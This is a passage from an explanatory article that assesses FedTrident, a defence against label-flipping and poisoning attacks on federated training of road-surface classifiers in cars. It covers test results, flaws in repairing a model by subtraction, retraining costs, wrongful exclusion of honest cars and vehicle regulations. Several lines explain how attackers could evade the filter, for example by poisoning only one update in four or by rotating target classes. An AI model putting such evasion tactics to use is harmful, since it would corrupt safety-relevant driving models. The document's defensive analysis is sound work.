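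A car that poisons one in every four updates can avoid exclusion indefinitely, because three accepted updates restore the 0.15 it loses for one rejection. The server would still discard each malicious update it recognized.

### Results and assumptions

FedTrident's main tests used 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and selected 20 at random in each of 60 rounds. Over six networks and three tasks, average recall of the attacked class was 76.3% with no attack and about 33% under attack with plain averaging. DEFEND raised recall under attack to about 72%, and FedTrident raised it to 81.1%.

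The researchers also tested FedTrident without some of its parts. These are the recall figures for two of the networks:

| Network and task | No attack | Plain averaging | Filter only | Filter and exclusion | Full FedTrident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, friction | 72.3% | 44.9% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18, material | 82.2% | 35.5% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-18, unevenness | 67.9% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
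| EfficientNet-B1, friction | 75.7% | 38.1% | 64.5% | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B1, material | 79.3% | 51.2% | 75.8% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| EfficientNet-B1, unevenness | 80.5% | 39.4% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 80.8% |

(All columns except "No attack" are under attack.)

On average, excluding malicious cars from later rounds added 11.3 points to the filter's recall, and repairing the damage they had already done added another 4.8.

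Two of the plain-averaging results look like copying errors. All three ResNet-18 figures for unevenness, including accuracy and attack success rate, match those from the earlier 40-client study to two decimal places. The three ResNet-18 figures for friction are the same as another network's figures for material. These errors would affect the estimate of the attack's damage, but not FedTrident's scores.

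The defence also worked when attackers changed their target. In one test, recall was still 78.9% after they relabelled water as wet road for 10 rounds and then as dry road for 50. With one small network and attacker shares from 0% to 40%, at most 7.8% of the attacked class's images were classified as the class the attackers wanted. In a harder task with 27 combined surface types, average recall was 74.4%, close to the 75.3% without an attack.

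Liu and Papadimitratos assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious, that the server is trustworthy and that attackers can't influence which clients it selects. The server must also read individual updates and link a car's updates across rounds, so the defence wouldn't work with standard secure aggregation.

The method also depends on attackers being common. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, about one round in 3,300 has no attacker. In the million-car fleet with 100 compromised cars, about 90% of rounds have none, but the server still divides the updates into two groups and discards one. Because some rounds have no attackers, FLARE used a clustering method that doesn't fix the number of groups, according to the 2025 paper. If each honest car had a random 50% chance of landing in the discarded group each round, one in eight would be excluded after its first three rounds. Cars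 that drive in snow could be excluded more often, because their updates resemble one another every time.

FedTrident had a low attack success rate when no clients were malicious, but that rate doesn't measure how many honest cars it excluded. It also hasn't been tested against attackers who know how the filter works. They could, for example, choose different target classes so that their updates no longer form the denser group. A backdoor with a rare trigger is a different problem because it may hardly change the output neurons.

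### Whether subtraction repairs the model

When the server excludes car *a*, FedTrident calculates the repaired model as

$$w' = w - \frac{1}{M_a}\sum_t \Delta w_a^t$$

The sum covers the car's accepted updates, and $M_a$ is the average number of updates the server accepted per round, counting only rounds that included the car's updates. The printed algorithm instead divides by the number of cars selected. If the server selected 20 cars and accepted 14 updates, dividing by 20 removes only 70% of the car's actual contribution.

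Even with the right divisor, subtracting the attacker's updates may not produce the model that would have existed without the attacker. Honest cars computed their later updates from a poisoned model, so those updates already partly correct for the poisoning.

Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1 and each honest car sends an update that would move it halfway there. The parameter starts at 0. In the first round, four honest cars each send +0.5 and an attacker sends −1, so the average update raises the parameter to 0.2. The server selects only honest cars in the next two rounds, which raise the parameter to 0.6 and then 0.8. Without the attacker, it would have reached 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 after the three rounds.

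The server now identifies the attacker and subtracts its contribution of −0.2, which raises the parameter from 0.8 to 1.0. Without the attack, the parameter would have been 0.875, so it was 0.075 too low before the repair and is 0.125 too high afterwards. The subtraction overcorrects because the honest cars had already repaired most of the damage.

The result in this example equals the best value only by coincidence. If the attacker had sent −2, the same steps would give 0.75 before the repair and 1.15 after it.

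The experiments show a similar overshoot. For ResNet-18 on friction, full FedTrident reached 88.0% recall on water, nearly 16 points more than the unattacked model. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 85.2% and 85.3%. If the six surface classes have equal numbers of test images, recall on the other five must have been about 3 points lower on average. Subtraction isn't the only possible cause, since recall was already above the no-attack level before the repair in four of the table's six rows. Still, high recall is weak evidence that the repair restored the original course of training.

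Liu and Papadimitratos acknowledge the problem by including a correction term in their derivation for the effect on later updates. They then drop the term, arguing that less error accumulates when the server excludes an attacker early. In their simulation, a client takes part about once every five rounds, so the server could exclude one after three straight rejections, at around round 15. About 45 rounds of training would then remain to smooth out any mistakes, but none would remain if the server found the attacker just before release.

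Subtracting an attacker's updates could work better on parameters that honest cars never change. If an attacker moves such a parameter by 0.2 and no later update changes it, subtracting 0.2 restores it. Some backdoors use parameters that honest training rarely changes, but FedTrident's experiments don't test backdoors.

A better test would compare the repaired model's predictions with those of a model trained from scratch on data from only the 70 honest clients. The existing no-attack run also uses data from the 30 clients that turn malicious in the other runs.

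### Going back and training again

The server can instead return to a model saved before the first malicious update and repeat the later rounds without the excluded cars, which removes their influence on the result. This works only if the company has found all the attackers, because any it missed can take part again.

Saved models take little storage. A copy of ResNet-18 is about 43 megabytes, so copies from 500 rounds need about 21 gigabytes. FedTrident's repair also requires a running total of each car's updates, because the server doesn't know in advance which cars it will exclude. For its 100 simulated clients, these totals need about 4 gigabytes. In the million-car fleet, about 394,000 different cars take part in 500 rounds, and their totals would need about 17 terabytes. Storing every update separately would take about 21 terabytes, so keeping totals saves little storage when most cars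 take part only once. The totals can also reveal something about each car's recordings, so privacy is a reason not to keep them for months.

Retraining takes far longer. With 100 compromised cars in the million-car fleet, the first malicious update arrives after about ten rounds on average. If the company discovers the attack at round 500, it has to repeat about 490 rounds. At one round a night, that takes 16 months, and cars may have deleted the recordings they used the first time.

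Liu and Papadimitratos describe other methods that fall between subtraction and full retraining. One subtracts the malicious updates and trains the repaired model to imitate the old model's outputs, which recovers ordinary accuracy. Another, PeriRecover, estimates what the clean updates would have been, but it needs extensive records and assumes the loss changes smoothly. A carmaker with good labelled data can also retrain the model on its own computers, as in the experiments by Fenaux and colleagues.

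The company can immediately put an earlier model back in the cars, whichever method it uses. But it needs to know when the attack began, because the previous release may contain the same backdoor.

### Excluding a car and the cost of a mistake

The vehicle certificates described earlier can also be used to prove that a car sent a particular update. When FLARE excludes a car, the server reports it to the authority that issued its certificate, and the authority can revoke some or all of the car's credentials.

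A training job of 60 nightly rounds takes two months, far longer than a pseudonym lasts. Liu and Papadimitratos don't explain how the server links a car's updates after its pseudonym changes. The car could use a separate identifier for each job, which would preserve its rating during that job without letting the server follow it to the next. Even then, cars in the million-car fleet take part so rarely that, at one round a night, a car would take about eight years to be rejected three times. A rating system like FedTrident's is therefore practical only where the same cars return often.

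Medam warns that an attacker can switch to a new pseudonym before news of a revocation reaches other vehicles. This is a serious problem for warnings sent directly between cars, because the receiving car has to decide at once whether to trust them, but a training server can wait and check each car with the authority before accepting its update. Medam also notes that attackers spread across regional training groups may be too few to detect in any one group, which is a reason to share evidence between regions.

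Wrongly excluding one of the few cars that drive on ice can make the shared model worse on ice, much as discarding its updates does. FedTrident's repair step would also subtract the car's earlier contributions to the model. Revoking the car's credentials would do more immediate harm, because other vehicles would then reject its genuine hazard warnings.

When attackers are rare, even an accurate system can exclude more honest cars than compromised ones. Suppose it catches 95% of compromised cars and wrongly excludes only 0.1% of honest ones. In a fleet of a million cars with 100 compromised, it would exclude 95 attackers and about 1,000 honest cars. A cautious operator would therefore first pause a suspicious car's participation, then check whether other cars in the same conditions send similar updates, and request revocation only with stronger evidence. The owner also needs a way to appeal.

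### What the regulations and standards require

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, in countries that apply the regulation. The carmaker must have a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the cars' time on the road. The carmaker must also assess and reduce risks, including those from suppliers, monitor for attacks, respond to them and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through the carmaker's back-end servers. A server that combines updates from cars would reasonably belong in the risk assessment, but the regulation doesn't specify a test for a poisoned model.

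UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates, which would include a new driving model sent to customers' cars. The carmaker must keep track of software versions, protect updates from tampering and assess whether an update affects safety or any approved system. If the update changes an approved system, the carmaker may need further approval before releasing it. When an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

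A poisoned model can meet those technical requirements. Its digital signature proves that it came from the carmaker and that nobody changed it on the way, but the poisoning happened before the carmaker signed it. The model also installs normally, so the rule about failed updates doesn't help. Restoring the old model is also a software update, which the carmaker should prepare and assess in advance.

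ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI system, manage the quality of its data, test it, present a reasoned case that it is safe and monitor it in use. The specification mainly covers errors and weaknesses in AI systems, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity.

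None of these three documents has a part on federated training. Their general duties still apply, but federated training makes some of them harder to meet. A carmaker that never sees the cars' recordings can't inspect them for quality or wrong labels, so its safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished model and records of how the server accepted updates. Medam also finds that no automotive cybersecurity standard specifies what an automated security system may do without human approval. Medam discusses systems that block messages between vehicles, but the same question applies to a server that automatically revokes a car's credentials.
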